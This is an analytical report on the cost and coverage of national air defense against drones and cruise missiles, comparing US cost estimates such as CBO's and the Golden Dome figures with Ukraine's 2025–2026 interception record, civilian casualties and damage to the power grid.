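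The $13 billion in the bottom row is an unrealistic estimate of the cost of protecting urban America, because it assumes urban land comes in blocks of 557 square miles. Much of it lies in scattered towns that would each need their own equipment. Cities are also harder to defend. According to the Congressional Budget Office, stray radio signals shorten the range at which a detector can pick out a drone's link, and falling debris endangers people below. The office adds that, because of this danger, policy may limit how far from a base the military can use interceptors.

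These figures exclude replacement, support and crews. With those included, defending the contiguous United States for 20 years would cost about $2.7 trillion and take 350,000 soldiers at the widest spacing, one site per 557 square miles. At one site per 25 square miles, it would cost about $60 trillion and take nearly 8 million soldiers.

### Coverage without capacity

The figures so far are prices for coverage. To see how much capacity a country would need, suppose an attacker has 1,000 drones and the country has 100 zones too far apart to help each other. The attacker can send every drone to any one zone, and stopping them with one interceptor each takes 1,000 interceptors there. Since the defenders don't know which zone the attacker will choose, they need 1,000 in every zone, or 100,000 in total, of which 99,000 would go unused in the attack.

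If an interceptor costs as much as a drone, the defender has to spend 100 times as much as the attacker. If it costs a tenth as much, the defender still has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. Cheap interceptor drones like those Ukraine builds reduce the cost of each shot but not the factor of 100, which comes from geography.

Real interceptors also miss. If each one works 80 percent of the time, firing one at each drone lets 200 through. Firing two at each lets about 40 through and doubles the national stock to 200,000. If the defenders have time to see which drones survive the first shot and fire again only at those, they get the same result with about 1,200 interceptors per zone, or 120,000 in all. Early detection can therefore save a good deal of money on weapons.

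Sharing saves much more.

| Arrangement | Interceptors needed if none miss |
|---|---|
| Each zone relies on its own | 100,000 |
| Groups of four zones share a stock | 25,000 |
| 200 in each zone and a mobile reserve of 800 | 20,800 |
| Every interceptor can reach every zone | 1,000 |

Doubling an interceptor's range quadruples the area it can reach. Once neighboring zones are close enough to share interceptors, doubling the range again cuts the stock needed to about a quarter, so the longer-range weapon is worth buying as long as it costs less than four times as much. This is one reason militaries have traditionally bought expensive long-range missiles. It is also an argument against very cheap interceptors that can protect only the place where they stand.

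In theory, a mobile reserve does about as well. Each zone has enough interceptors for the first 200 drones, and the reserve of 800 deals with the rest wherever they go. If the attacker splits its drones evenly between two zones, each zone needs 300 interceptors from the reserve, which has enough for both. But the reserve has to arrive before the zone runs out of its own interceptors. A long-range drone takes two hours to fly 300 kilometers, and in that time trucks might cover 100 kilometers and aircraft could go much further. A short-range drone launched from a nearby field arrives within a few minutes, too soon for a reserve traveling by road to help. The reserve could also go to the wrong place if drones change course late.

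The idle stock is less wasteful in a long war than in a single attack. The country needs all 100,000 interceptors in place on the first night, but if the defenders can move them between zones from one night to the next, they will last through 100 nights of 1,000 drones each.

### A perimeter against cruise missiles

In 2021, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of defending the contiguous United States against cruise missiles rather than drones. Because cruise missiles fly low, the height of the radar mattered most. Breaking Defense listed how many radars of each kind continuous coverage of the perimeter would take for a missile flying at 300 feet. The middle column below shows the results of the horizon formula for the same heights.

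| Radar platform and height | Horizon | Number for an unbroken perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Ground sites, 700 feet | 100 km | 150 |
| Tethered balloons, 10,000 feet | 267 km | 50 |
| Radar aircraft, 30,000 feet | 433 km | 31 |
| High-altitude drones, 60,000 feet | 597 km | 23 |

Multiplying the number of radars by the horizon gives between 13,300 and 15,000 kilometers in every row. Spacing radars one horizon apart along a 14,000-kilometer border would give about the same counts, so simple geometry accounts for most of them. Height has diminishing returns. A radar at 60,000 feet is 86 times as high as one at 700 feet but replaces only six or seven of them. It also has to stay aloft, so keeping one high-altitude drone over each of 23 positions takes 64 drones, and keeping a radar aircraft at each of 31 positions takes 124 aircraft. The study also considered using satellites, which would take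 78.

The cheapest cruise missile defense designs in the CBO study combined airborne or space-based radars with long-range missiles and fighters, and would cost between $75 billion and $180 billion over 20 years. The most expensive would cost $466 billion. Operating costs alone would run from $700 million to $18 billion a year. Sherman (2021) reported in *CBO says homeland cruise missile defense system 'feasible but expensive'* that even at these costs, the system would protect only the lower 48 states, and an adversary could still defeat it by launching from near the border in Mexico or Canada, or from a ship near the coast.

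The perimeter count applies reasonably well to long-range attack drones, which also fly low and which a radar can track for many kilometers as they approach, but it applies poorly to small drones. With a radar range of 10 kilometers, a 14,000-kilometer line would need 700 radars even if their coverage circles only touched, and it would still leave the interior uncovered.

### A few areas instead of a perimeter

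In *North America Is a Region, Too*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report, Karako, Strohmeyer and colleagues (2022) propose a plan that abandons perimeter defense. It would cost $32.7 billion over 20 years. According to Defense News' *Pentagon plan for homeland cruise missile defense taking shape*, $14.9 billion of that would buy the equipment and $17.8 billion would run it.

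The plan has five layers. The outermost monitors foreign bomber and submarine bases for unusual activity. The second uses over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere and can detect aircraft thousands of kilometers away. The third uses existing radars, including those for air traffic control and weather forecasting. Strohmeyer, an Air Force officer, showed a weather radar detecting a flock of birds as it took off, suggesting that such radars could help track small targets, although they scan slowly and perform poorly at low altitude. The last two layers are a handful of heavily defended regions and a mobile force of fighters and radar aircraft.

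The defended regions are the most relevant layer for defending a population. At CSIS's *Homeland Cruise Missile Defense* panel, Strohmeyer described a standard region as about 500 kilometers across, or 200,000 square kilometers, with radars and cameras on 19 towers. It has 48 medium-range interceptors and eight long-range ones. One such region would cover nearly four-fifths of Veldia. The United States would get five, which would cover about 13 percent of its contiguous land if none overlapped. In the plan's last phase, several would grow to 25 towers and 72 medium-range interceptors.

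Wes Rumbaugh, who did the CSIS costing, attributed most of the gap with the Congressional Budget Office's estimates to assumptions about what to defend and how, and very little to prices. A perimeter needs many platforms. Relying on one type of sensor for warning pushed the office toward aircraft and satellites, and keeping aircraft in the air around the clock is expensive. The CSIS figure also includes only the years in which each part of the system is running, while the office's method assumes 20 years of operation for the whole system. On that basis, the CSIS system would cost $24.5 billion to operate and about $39 billion in total, still about half the price of the cheapest perimeter. The estimate could also rise if existing phone towers can't carry as many of the radars as it assumes.

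The low price depends on a judgment about what attackers would target. Karako told the panel that population centers "may not necessarily be the most significant target" for a non-nuclear strategic attack. The plan is designed for an adversary trying to stop American forces from leaving for a war overseas, and Air Force Magazine reported that its radars cluster in the mid-Atlantic and Northeast, along much of the Pacific coast and in part of the South. Many people live in those regions, so the plan would also protect much of the population, although that is not its aim. However, an attacker who considered every person an equally good target could strike the 87 percent of the land that the plan doesn't cover.

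Defenders of such a region would have more time against slow drones than against cruise missiles. A cruise missile flying the 250 kilometers to the center leaves them almost 15 minutes to decide and engage, while a drone at 150 kilometers an hour takes 100 minutes to cover the same distance. But drones arriving by the hundred would soon exhaust the 56 interceptors, all of which are missiles designed for more expensive targets.

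### The $1.2 trillion shield

CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026) estimates that Golden Dome, the shield President Trump ordered for the whole country, would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Most of that has little to do with drones. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that $743 billion would go to interceptors in orbit, enough to engage ten intercontinental ballistic missiles launched at about the same time.

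The part closest to an area defense against drones is a layer of 35 regional sectors, which costs $187 billion. Each sector would include 24 Sentinel radars for watching low altitudes, 84 Patriot missiles and 20 SM-6 missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome Could Require 7800 Space Interceptors* (2026). The Patriots and SM-6s could engage cruise missiles and some aircraft, while the sector's other 44 interceptors are for ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons. CBO chose 35 sectors so that the entire country, including Alaska and Hawaii, would have some protection in the last stage of a missile's flight.

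This is full coverage in a sense, but each of the 35 sectors has only 104 of the 3,640 Patriots and SM-6s. If the defenders fire two at each target, a sector can engage 52 low-flying weapons before it runs out. An attacker with 1,000 long-range drones could send them all to one sector and exhaust its missiles with the first 52, even though the country has more than three missiles for every drone.

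The Pentagon disputes estimates of this kind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* gives the department's own figure as about $185 billion over ten years, and reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, thinks outside analysts have made wrong assumptions about a largely classified design. The actual design may well be smaller or cheaper. A smaller one would cover fewer places or have fewer interceptors at each, so it would not help much against drones arriving together.

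### Why nobody has priced small drones nationwide

*Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* (Harrison, 2025) comes closest to giving a national price for drone defense. Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, costed six versions of a national shield, one of which concentrates on drones, cruise missiles and aircraft. That version would use lasers and similar weapons, radar balloons, and large numbers of short- and medium-range interceptors, and would cost $252 billion over 20 years on top of spending already planned. It would protect major population centers, important bases, ports and other strategic infrastructure. This is a long defended asset list with cities near the top, so people elsewhere would get only the protection that happens to reach them.

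| Study | Threats | What it protects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, 2021 | Cruise missiles | Contiguous United States | $75–466 billion over 20 years |
| Karako and colleagues, 2022 | Mainly cruise missiles | Five large regions | $32.7 billion over 20 years |
| Harrison, 2025 | Drones, cruise missiles, aircraft | Major cities, bases, ports | $252 billion over 20 years |
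| CBO, May 2026 | Ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles | All 50 states | $1.2 trillion over 20 years |
| Congressional Budget Office, July 2026 | Small drones | One base | $74 million, then $5 million a year |

The prices are in dollars of different years, but inflation matters far less than the differences in what the money buys. Only the last row, which has the smallest area, covers small drones alone.

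Part of the explanation is that nobody in government asked for a cost estimate of nationwide drone defense. The leaders of a House subcommittee on tactical forces requested the July 2026 study, and they asked about military installations. The order behind the $1.2 trillion estimate was mainly about missiles, and CBO added counter-drone equipment to that design only to protect the shield's own interceptor sites. CSIS treated defense against small drones as a mission its system might take on later.

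Small drones can be detected only at short range, which is one reason for analysts not to estimate the cost of defending a whole territory against them. Each of the 19 towers in a CSIS region covers more than 10,000 square kilometers. With radars that detect a small drone at 10 kilometers, the same region would need about 770. The 35 sectors of the national shield have 840 Sentinel radars, and if each could detect a small drone at that distance, together they would cover an area equal to about 3 percent of the contiguous United States. Most weapons suited to small drones also cannot cover wide areas. The Congressional Budget Office left lasers out of its 2021 designs because their range would probably be too short to do so.

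Lieutenant General A. C. Roper, then deputy commander of US Northern Command, said in 2022 that a Patriot or similar battery on every street corner was "both infeasible and unaffordable." That is certainly true of Patriots, but less clear for the cheaper equipment in the July 2026 study. With sites at the widest spacing, defending the whole contiguous country against small drones would cost about $2.7 trillion over 20 years, or $135 billion a year. That is below the limit Harrison set for the most ambitious of the six shields, which could take up to a quarter of the defense budget, about $220 billion, in any single year. But the defense would be thin, leaving many homes with one layer of protection and almost no warning. With a site for every 25 square miles, the cost would be about $3 trillion a year, more than three times the defense budget.

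## How Ukraine has tried to cover its whole country

Ukraine has built a drone defense for a whole country, something no American agency has priced. It built the defense in wartime with equipment that was cheap, donated or already in service, and Russia has attacked it almost daily since 2024. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII*, Marcus Welsch counted about 56,700 air attacks on civilian targets in Ukraine in 2025, more than four times as many as the year before. Drones made up 96 percent of them. According to the Ukrainian Air Force, 8,424 of the attacks, or about 15 percent, got through.

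Ukraine has tested national coverage more fully than any other country, but only against long-range drones. Its network does little for towns so close to the front that short-range drones can reach them.

### Microphones and radars

The cheapest part of the system is Sky Fortress, a network of microphones that detect the sound of drone engines. A computer combines reports from several microphones to work out a drone's course. General James Hecker, who then commanded US air forces in Europe, said in 2024 that Ukraine had nearly 10,000 of these sensors and that each cost $400 to $500. At that price the whole network cost no more than $5 million, about a fifteenth of what the Congressional Budget Office's fullest option would cost for a single base. The two are not equivalent, because the microphones cannot stop a drone, but the low price explains how a country at war could afford sensors nearly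 everywhere. Spread evenly over Ukraine's 600,000 square kilometers, 10,000 sensors would stand just under 8 kilometers apart.

The number of microphones a country needs depends on the size of its territory. A network that can follow ten drones across a province needs few more microphones to follow a hundred. Empty steppe needs about as many microphones per square kilometre as a city, because a drone bound for the city may cross the steppe first.

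Radar can locate a drone more precisely than sound can. Given the 42-kilometer horizon calculated earlier for a low-flying drone, about 130 radars would cover a country of Ukraine's size if the land were flat and no radar broke down. Ukraine does not publish how many it has. Interceptor drones depend heavily on accurate tracking. Welsch (2026) explains in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* that Ukraine has to calculate a drone's flight path in advance, because an interceptor is only slightly faster than its target and a small error can make it miss.

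### Guns, interceptor drones and aircraft

Mobile fire groups, the gun crews that the microphones direct, are cheap to run. Each protects only the few kilometers around it, so the number needed depends mostly on how much territory they must cover. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) cites a Royal United Services Institute assessment that guns, shoulder-fired missiles and mobile short-range systems stop ordinary Shaheds cheaply and save expensive missiles for harder targets.

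Interceptor drones extend the reach of a ground crew. Common Ukrainian models cost a few thousand dollars or less, fly at around 300 kilometers an hour and have a range of a few tens of kilometers. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors flew nearly 55 percent more sorties in March 2026 than in February, and that by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types.

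In July 2025, President Zelensky set a goal of at least 1,000 interceptors a day. Russia launched about 220 long-range drones a day in April 2026, so meeting the goal would have provided four or five interceptors per drone. About 24 drones a day still got through, partly because many interceptors go to the front to hunt reconnaissance drones. Distance probably explains the rest, since an interceptor in Lviv cannot help Kharkiv that night, as in the earlier example of 100 zones too far apart to help each other.

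A fighter can cover several provinces, so it comes closest to the arrangement in which every zone draws on one shared stock. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December 2026 that F-16s were shooting down 40 percent of the jet-powered drones that Russia now uses (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) counts 2,688 jet drones brought down that month. If the F-16s' share was the same in October, they shot down about 1,075 in 31 days, compared with some 1,300 targets of all kinds in the roughly 15 months to November 2025. Drapatyi also said that air-to-air missiles are running short. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Ukraine has changed its fighter tactics and armed other aircraft to make each interception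 cheaper.

Jammers that disrupt satellite navigation work on every drone in the area that relies on it, so a larger attack does not use them up. Since late 2025, the government has also allowed companies that run critical infrastructure to form their own air defense groups within the Air Force's command system. These groups add crews without drawing many soldiers from the army, but they are point defense, since a company has much less reason to protect a nearby village than its own substation.

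| Layer | What determines how much the country needs |
|---|---|
| Microphones, radars, navigation jammers | Territory |
| Gun crews | Mostly territory |
| Interceptor drones | Territory for the crews, size of attack for the drones |
| Fighters and their missiles | Mostly size of attack |
| Company groups | Number of sites |

None of these needs grows directly with population. Population matters when commanders decide where to put equipment that is too scarce to go everywhere.

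### The monthly record

Welsch publishes the Air War Monitor with Kyiv Dialogue, a civil society platform, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. The launch figures come from Ukrainian Air Force reports. Welsch adds regional authorities' information on targets and damage, and checks the database against the daily reports of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Where a count is unclear, Welsch uses the lowest plausible figure. The database holds about 117,300 attacks since 2022.

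| Month | Long-range drones launched | Interception rate | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | 98% | 90 |
| October 2025 | | 80% | more than 1,000 |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | 987 |
| March 2026 | about 6,450 | 90% | 671 |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 89% | 722 |
| May 2026 | about 7,500 | 91.5% | 634 |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | 571 |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | about 640 |

The recovery in the spring of 2026 is the best evidence that a national defense can improve under heavy attack. Russia launched over 2,000 more drones in May than in December, but about 350 fewer got through. Harasym and colleagues credit interceptor drones and think the interceptors forced Russia to launch fewer drones in the following months. Welsch attributes the decline in launches to Russian factories switching from propeller drones to jets. Russia was also sending more of its older drones to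 the front. These explanations are compatible, since Russia had a reason to switch if interceptors made propeller drones poor value for money.

Welsch writes that July's lower rate caused 160 additional drone hits on infrastructure. That number matches 3.3 percent of the 4,861 drones launched, so it seems to be how many more drones got through than would have at June's rate. Russia launched fewer drones in July, so only about 70 more got through than in June, and some of those will have hit nothing.

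The decline continued through the summer. The Shahed Tracker project, which works from Air Force reports, put August's rate at 83 percent, according to the Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch, Sep. 3–7, 2026* (2026). The themes of the Monitor's autumn issue were Russia's winter campaign, the pressure on Kyiv and the dominance of jet drones, according to Kyiv Dialogue. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), from the anonymous newsletter Owl Insight, counts 6,421 drones launched in November and 5,284 brought down, or 82 percent. Its drone figures fit the official ones for the last full week of the month, but its missile totals can't be right, since they show more missiles shot down than launched.

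### What an 89 percent interception rate means

April 2026 was a fairly good month for the defense. Russia launched 6,583 long-range drones, and Ukraine reported stopping 5,861 of them. The other 722 hit 595 targets, or about 20 a day. If Ukraine had stopped 98 percent of the drones, as it did in February 2025, about 130 would have got through.

When the interception rate is high, small changes in it make a large difference to how many drones get through. Raising the rate from 89 to 94.5 percent would halve that number. The size of the attack matters as much. If 1,000 drones attack in a month, a rate of 89 percent lets through 110, which is close to what Ukraine experienced in February 2025 and considered a success.

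The total of 6,583 includes decoys, which made up about 35 percent of April's launches, so roughly 4,280 of the drones were Shaheds. If all 722 drones that got through were Shaheds, the interception rate for Shaheds was 83 percent rather than 89 percent. If one Shahed hit each of the 595 targets and the rest of the 722 were decoys, the rate was 86 percent. The true figure is probably near this range, although some of the smaller drones that analysts class as decoys can carry explosives.

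Official figures for October show the same thing. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) excludes decoys and reports that Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of the 6,473 Shaheds launched. That is 75 percent, which leaves 1,614 not stopped. Comparing this with the Ministry of Defence's count for the month suggests that Ukraine also brought down about 2,280 decoys and similar drones. If those were nine-tenths of the decoys and similar drones launched, including them would raise October's rate to 79 percent.

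Both ways of counting are honest. Crews have to deal with decoys much as they deal with Shaheds, so the larger total is a fair measure of their work. The number of armed drones matters more to people under the flight path.

### How far to trust the counts

Ukraine's reports may overstate its success. Two crews may claim the same drone, and a drone that crashes on its own can count as a success for jamming. Ukraine also restricts reporting of damage to avoid helping Russian planners.

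Welsch estimates that true interception rates may be up to 5 percent higher than the Monitor's because of gaps in reporting during heavy attacks. He also notes that the Monitor's launch totals differ by only 1.6 percent from those of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Center's figures also draw on Ukrainian Air Force reports, so the close match mainly shows that both groups copied and added the numbers correctly. The Monitor contains small errors, such as giving the number of drones that got through in November 2025 as both 844 and 884.

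Officials' spoken estimates tend to be higher than the reported counts. On September 1, the Air Force's spokesman said that Ukraine was intercepting around 60 percent of jet drones and that Russia had launched over 2,800 of them in August, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026) lists 1,460 jet drones brought down, at most 52 percent of the launches he cited. Drapatyi said in December that Ukraine stops 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. A week earlier, the General Staff had reported 91 percent for all drones other than jets, including decoys.

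Still, the trend is credible. Ukraine's government reported a fall from 98 to 80 percent during 2025 and another fall in the summer of 2026, while it was asking allies for equipment and telling its citizens that the defense worked. Lower figures might help persuade the allies, but a government inventing its figures would probably not have let them rise and fall so much.

A greater weakness for judging coverage is that the rates are national. A rate of 90 percent could mean that defenders stop nine in ten drones at every town, or that they stop nearly all of them at well-defended cities and hardly any in some districts.

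### Kyiv and smaller towns

The best published evidence on how evenly Ukraine's defenses cover the country comes from three large attacks aimed mainly at the capital, on June 15, July 2 and July 6. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, found that Ukraine stopped 93 to 96 percent of the drones in these attacks, compared with 90.1 percent in June as a whole. The rate was lower in smaller attacks spread over several regions. If large attacks aimed mainly at the capital accounted for 1,800 of June's 5,744 drones, and Ukraine stopped 94.5 percent of those, it stopped 88 percent of the rest. A drone sent elsewhere would then have been about twice as likely to get through.

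The largest attacks were the least successful, the opposite of what saturation alone would produce. Kyiv could evidently handle more than 600 drones in a night, but it did not have enough interceptors for ballistic missiles and stopped none of them on July 6.

The comparison has weaknesses. Large attacks may include more decoys, and the Air Force may call in every available aircraft and crew when it sees one coming. A town near the border would also have a lower interception rate than Kyiv, even with the same equipment, because drones pass fewer sensors and crews before reaching it. An ordinary Shahed flies 30 kilometers in about ten minutes but takes over three hours to fly 600 kilometers into the country. The figures are consistent with smaller places having thinner defenses, but they don't show how large the difference is.

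Exposure to attack varies far more than the interception rate. In 2025, Russia attacked the regions of Chernihiv, Donetsk and Zaporizhzhia up to 15 times as often as those in the west. Air strikes hit Kharkiv and its surroundings on 28 of the 30 days of June 2026, while the western regions reported none. Damage became more widespread in July, when the number of days with reported damage, added up across regions, rose to 233 from 177 in June.

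Despite its stronger defenses, Kyiv had more casualties in September than any other place in Ukraine, with 32 people killed and 340 injured, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026), which republishes a UN News report, says monitors recorded casualties in the capital on 22 of the month's 30 days. In the allocation models, the attacker strikes wherever the defense is weakest relative to the target's value. Russia appears to value the capital, the power grid and the ports so highly that it attacks them despite their defenses. Ukraine's record therefore shows how national coverage performs against an enemy whose targets are fairly predictable.

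### What wore the coverage down

Jet-powered drones did the most damage to the system in 2026. Russia launched about 350 in June, 1,500 in July and over 2,800 in August. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* gives a top speed of about 185 kilometers an hour for the ordinary model and 500 to 600 for the main jet-powered models.

The faster an attacking drone flies, the smaller the area each crew can protect. Suppose a radar detects a drone 42 kilometers from the town it is heading for, and two minutes later a crew launches an interceptor that flies at 300 kilometers an hour and has a range of 30 kilometers. An ordinary Shahed needs almost 14 minutes to reach the town, which gives the interceptor time to fly 58 kilometers, more than its range. A jet-powered drone flying at 500 kilometers an hour arrives in five minutes, which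 leaves time to fly only 15 kilometers. That halves the distance at which a crew can help and cuts the area it protects to a quarter. The country would need about four times as many crews for the same coverage, even if every interceptor could hit a jet.

Sensors further along the route can restore much of the lost warning time, which makes the national network more valuable against jets than against slow drones. They help less in places near the border. Microphones also locate jets less accurately, because sound takes about nine seconds to travel 3 kilometers, and a jet at 500 kilometers an hour moves more than a kilometer in that time.

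Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News* reports that gun crews lose most of their effectiveness against jet-powered drones, so defenders rely more on interceptor drones and missiles that cost considerably more per shot. At the end of August, Ukraine had only a few hundred drones that could catch the newest jets and needed thousands, according to an official quoted in Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026). Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the shift to jets, even though experience in the spring had shown how important it was to have the next interceptor ready in time.

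The defense did adapt. The table combines official counts and statements for jet drones alone.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Interception rate | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | over 2,800 | about 52% | over 1,300 |
| September | 2,730 | 55% | about 1,230 |
| October | about 4,100 | 66% | about 1,400 |
| November 22–28 | 1,126 | 77% | 255 |

In October, the interception rate for jets rose by 11 percentage points, but more jets got through because Russia launched half as many again. In the last week of November, the rate was higher and jets got through at a slower pace, but the 255 that did are still equivalent to about 1,100 a month. Roughly 70 other drones got through that week, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026), so jets made up nearly 80 percent of the drones that got through. They made up almost 60 percent of launches,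 according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). By December 6, Drapatyi claimed a rate of at least 80 percent for jets and called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation."

Jet drones are more expensive and harder to build than propeller drones, so Russia could launch fewer drones in total while its factories switched over. A defense that pushes the attacker toward more expensive weapons has partly succeeded, even if its interception rate falls.

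The effect of weather is harder to measure. Gun crews and interceptor pilots usually need to see the target, so fog and low cloud can weaken both layers on the same night. The rate was lowest from October to December 2025, between 80 and 84 percent. But Russia was also concentrating its attacks on the power grid in those months, and nobody has published figures that separate the two causes.

Training crews and supplying radars takes longer than making drones. A factory can double its output of interceptors within months, but each interceptor is of little use without a trained pilot and a good radar track. According to Harasym and colleagues, Ukraine still had to build the infrastructure for deploying the new interceptors in October. Some shortages had causes outside Ukraine, and Welsch links the low interception rate for ballistic missiles in April to American forces' heavy use of Patriot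 interceptors in the conflict with Iran.

### Deaths from long-range weapons

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verified that 372 civilians were killed and 1,981 injured in October 2026 (*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, 2026). Long-range drones and missiles caused 55 percent of these casualties, killing 177 civilians and injuring 1,108. In September, these weapons killed 165 and injured 1,119. Glide bombs and short-range drones caused most of the other casualties in October. Over the first ten months of the year, all weapons together killed 2,957 civilians and injured 17,218, which is 63 percent more casualties than in the same period of 2025. The Mission's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) adds that more civilians died in those ten months than in the whole of 2025.

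The UN's figures are independent of the Air Force's, but they combine drones and missiles, so they are not a simple check on the interception rate. On July 2, Ukraine stopped more than nine-tenths of the drones sent against Kyiv and nearly all the cruise missiles, but only 17 percent of the ballistic missiles, and 30 people in the city died. Welsch estimates that drones carried 28 percent of the explosive weight that got through in July, down from about 40 percent in 2025.

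In October, Ukraine failed to stop 1,614 Shaheds, and the UN verified that long-range weapons killed 177 civilians. If drones had caused all of those deaths, about one civilian would have died for every nine Shaheds that got through. The true ratio for drones is lower because missiles caused some of the deaths, although the UN's count leaves out deaths it could not verify.

So even 50 unstopped drones a day need not cause mass death, partly because Ukrainians have warning and shelter, and partly because Russia aimed many of the drones at transformers, railways and ports. The ratio is a poor guide to what would happen if an attacker aimed every drone at people, and it would also differ in a country where nobody had learned to respond to a siren.

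Air-raid alerts disrupt life in a city even when the drones are shot down just before they reach it. Meduza reports that on August 27 Kyiv had 13 alerts lasting 15 hours in all, a record for the war. Shops closed several times a day, and a growing number of people spent their nights in shelters. A lawmaker from the governing party said that the capital could officially become a front-line area, which would bring war-risk insurance and wage guarantees for utility workers.

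### Damage to the power supply

Ukraine could generate about 54.5 gigawatts of electricity before 2014. Capacity fell to 32 gigawatts after the 2022 invasion and was only about 12 in the summer of 2026, according to Welsch. Leakage accounts for only part of the decline. Russia occupies the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which alone could produce about 6 gigawatts, and missiles have done much of the heavy damage elsewhere. But the power supply shows how the effects of leakage accumulate. Russia damaged 9 gigawatts of capacity in the winter of 2025–26. By early May, Ukraine had restored about 4 gigawatts and connected 0.6 gigawatts of new storage. It entered the summer with a power deficit, and in October Russia stepped up its attacks on the grid again.

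A good but imperfect defense leaves fixed sites the most exposed. If each drone has a 90 percent chance of being stopped, independently of the others, a site that faces 20 of them has only a 12 percent chance of escaping untouched. At 99 percent, the chance is 82 percent. A large power plant may face that many drones repeatedly, and everyone it supplies loses power when it fails. An individual household faces far fewer, so the same 90 percent rate protects it far better. In December 2025, 920 drones and missiles hit only 420 different targets, an average of about two per target.

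Ukraine has coped with attacks on its grid by rationing power, importing electricity and repairing damage. Electricity imports rose by 54 percent in December 2025, and the government shortened the list of facilities exempt from power cuts to free about 800 megawatts for households. An attack on the Kyiv region on December 27 left nearly 600,000 people without power. In October 2026, the authorities introduced scheduled cuts across the whole country, including in places that no drone had hit. A drone that gets through can cut off heat in a village 300 kilometers away, so defending the grid also helps protect people whom no interceptor can reach.

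Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal put the cost of restoring the energy system before winter at about €500 million, plus €400 million for repairs at the state gas company. He expected Russia to attack water and sewage systems next and said people would find it hard to survive more than three days without them. He asked for Patriot interceptors, but also for protective structures, generators and small heating plants spread around the country, which would leave fewer people dependent on any one site.

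## What Russia, Israel and the Gulf states show about size and distance

Ukraine is large and borders its attacker, so we cannot separate the effects of size and distance from its record alone. Other countries that have faced drone attacks differ in both. Russia has 28 times Ukraine's area. Israel is tiny and about 1,000 kilometers from Iran. The United Arab Emirates is also small, but it is just across the Gulf from Iran.

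A larger territory should be harder to defend, but distance should help because a longer flight gives more crews a chance to shoot. If defenders stopped half of the remaining drones in every hour of flight, about 2 percent would complete a 1,000-kilometer trip, which takes a Shahed about 5.4 hours at 185 kilometers an hour. Over 150 kilometers, roughly the distance from Iran to Dubai, the flight takes less than 50 minutes and 57 percent would arrive. Actual results differ considerably from these figures, mainly because countries vary so much in how heavily they defend the route.

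### Russia's unverified totals

Russia says it shot down a then-record 1,336 drones on the night of November 15 to 16, 2026. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), which adds up the Defense Ministry's daily reports, lists 1,441 for the following night. The ministry claimed 15,800 drones in November, 19,000 in October and more than 122,000 since the start of the year, across 54 regions and three seas. *Russia downs 4,300 Ukrainian drones in December, setting new record, Moscow claims* (Brennan, 2026) reported 4,379 for December 2025, so the monthly claim more than tripled in under a year.

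The ministry counts only drones shot down, so nobody can work out from its reports how many got through. ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026) uses the number shot down as the number fired in its headline, which could be right only if none got through. But the article reports fires at four industrial sites in Azov, and debris that fell on a home in the Krasnodar region and injured six people.

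Thomas Withington, the British analyst who doubts that Russia designed its defenses to cover all its territory, told ABC News that, as a rule of thumb, about 10 percent of drones get through and hit their targets. The table applies that rate to the night's count, along with rates of 3 and 25 percent. The 3 percent comes from a claim by Russia's defense minister, and the 25 percent is the share of armed Shaheds that got through Ukraine's defenses in October.

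| Assumed leakage | Drones launched | Got through |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,377 | 41 |
| 10% | 1,484 | 148 |
| 25% | 1,781 | 445 |

Even if accurate, the same Russian announcement could mean that 41 drones got through or that 445 did. *Meduza*, an independent Russian outlet, said a similar claim of nearly a thousand drones in June was not credible.

Withington's 10 percent is a weak measure. It is a general estimate for drones and does not come from a count in Russia. It also doesn't distinguish getting past the defenses from hitting the target, although a drone may get through and then crash in a field. And a fixed percentage holds only if a defense facing twice as many drones stops twice as many, which it cannot do once the attack exceeds its capacity. Ukraine's leakage ranged from 2 to 20 percent within a single year, so 10 percent is only a plausible middle value.

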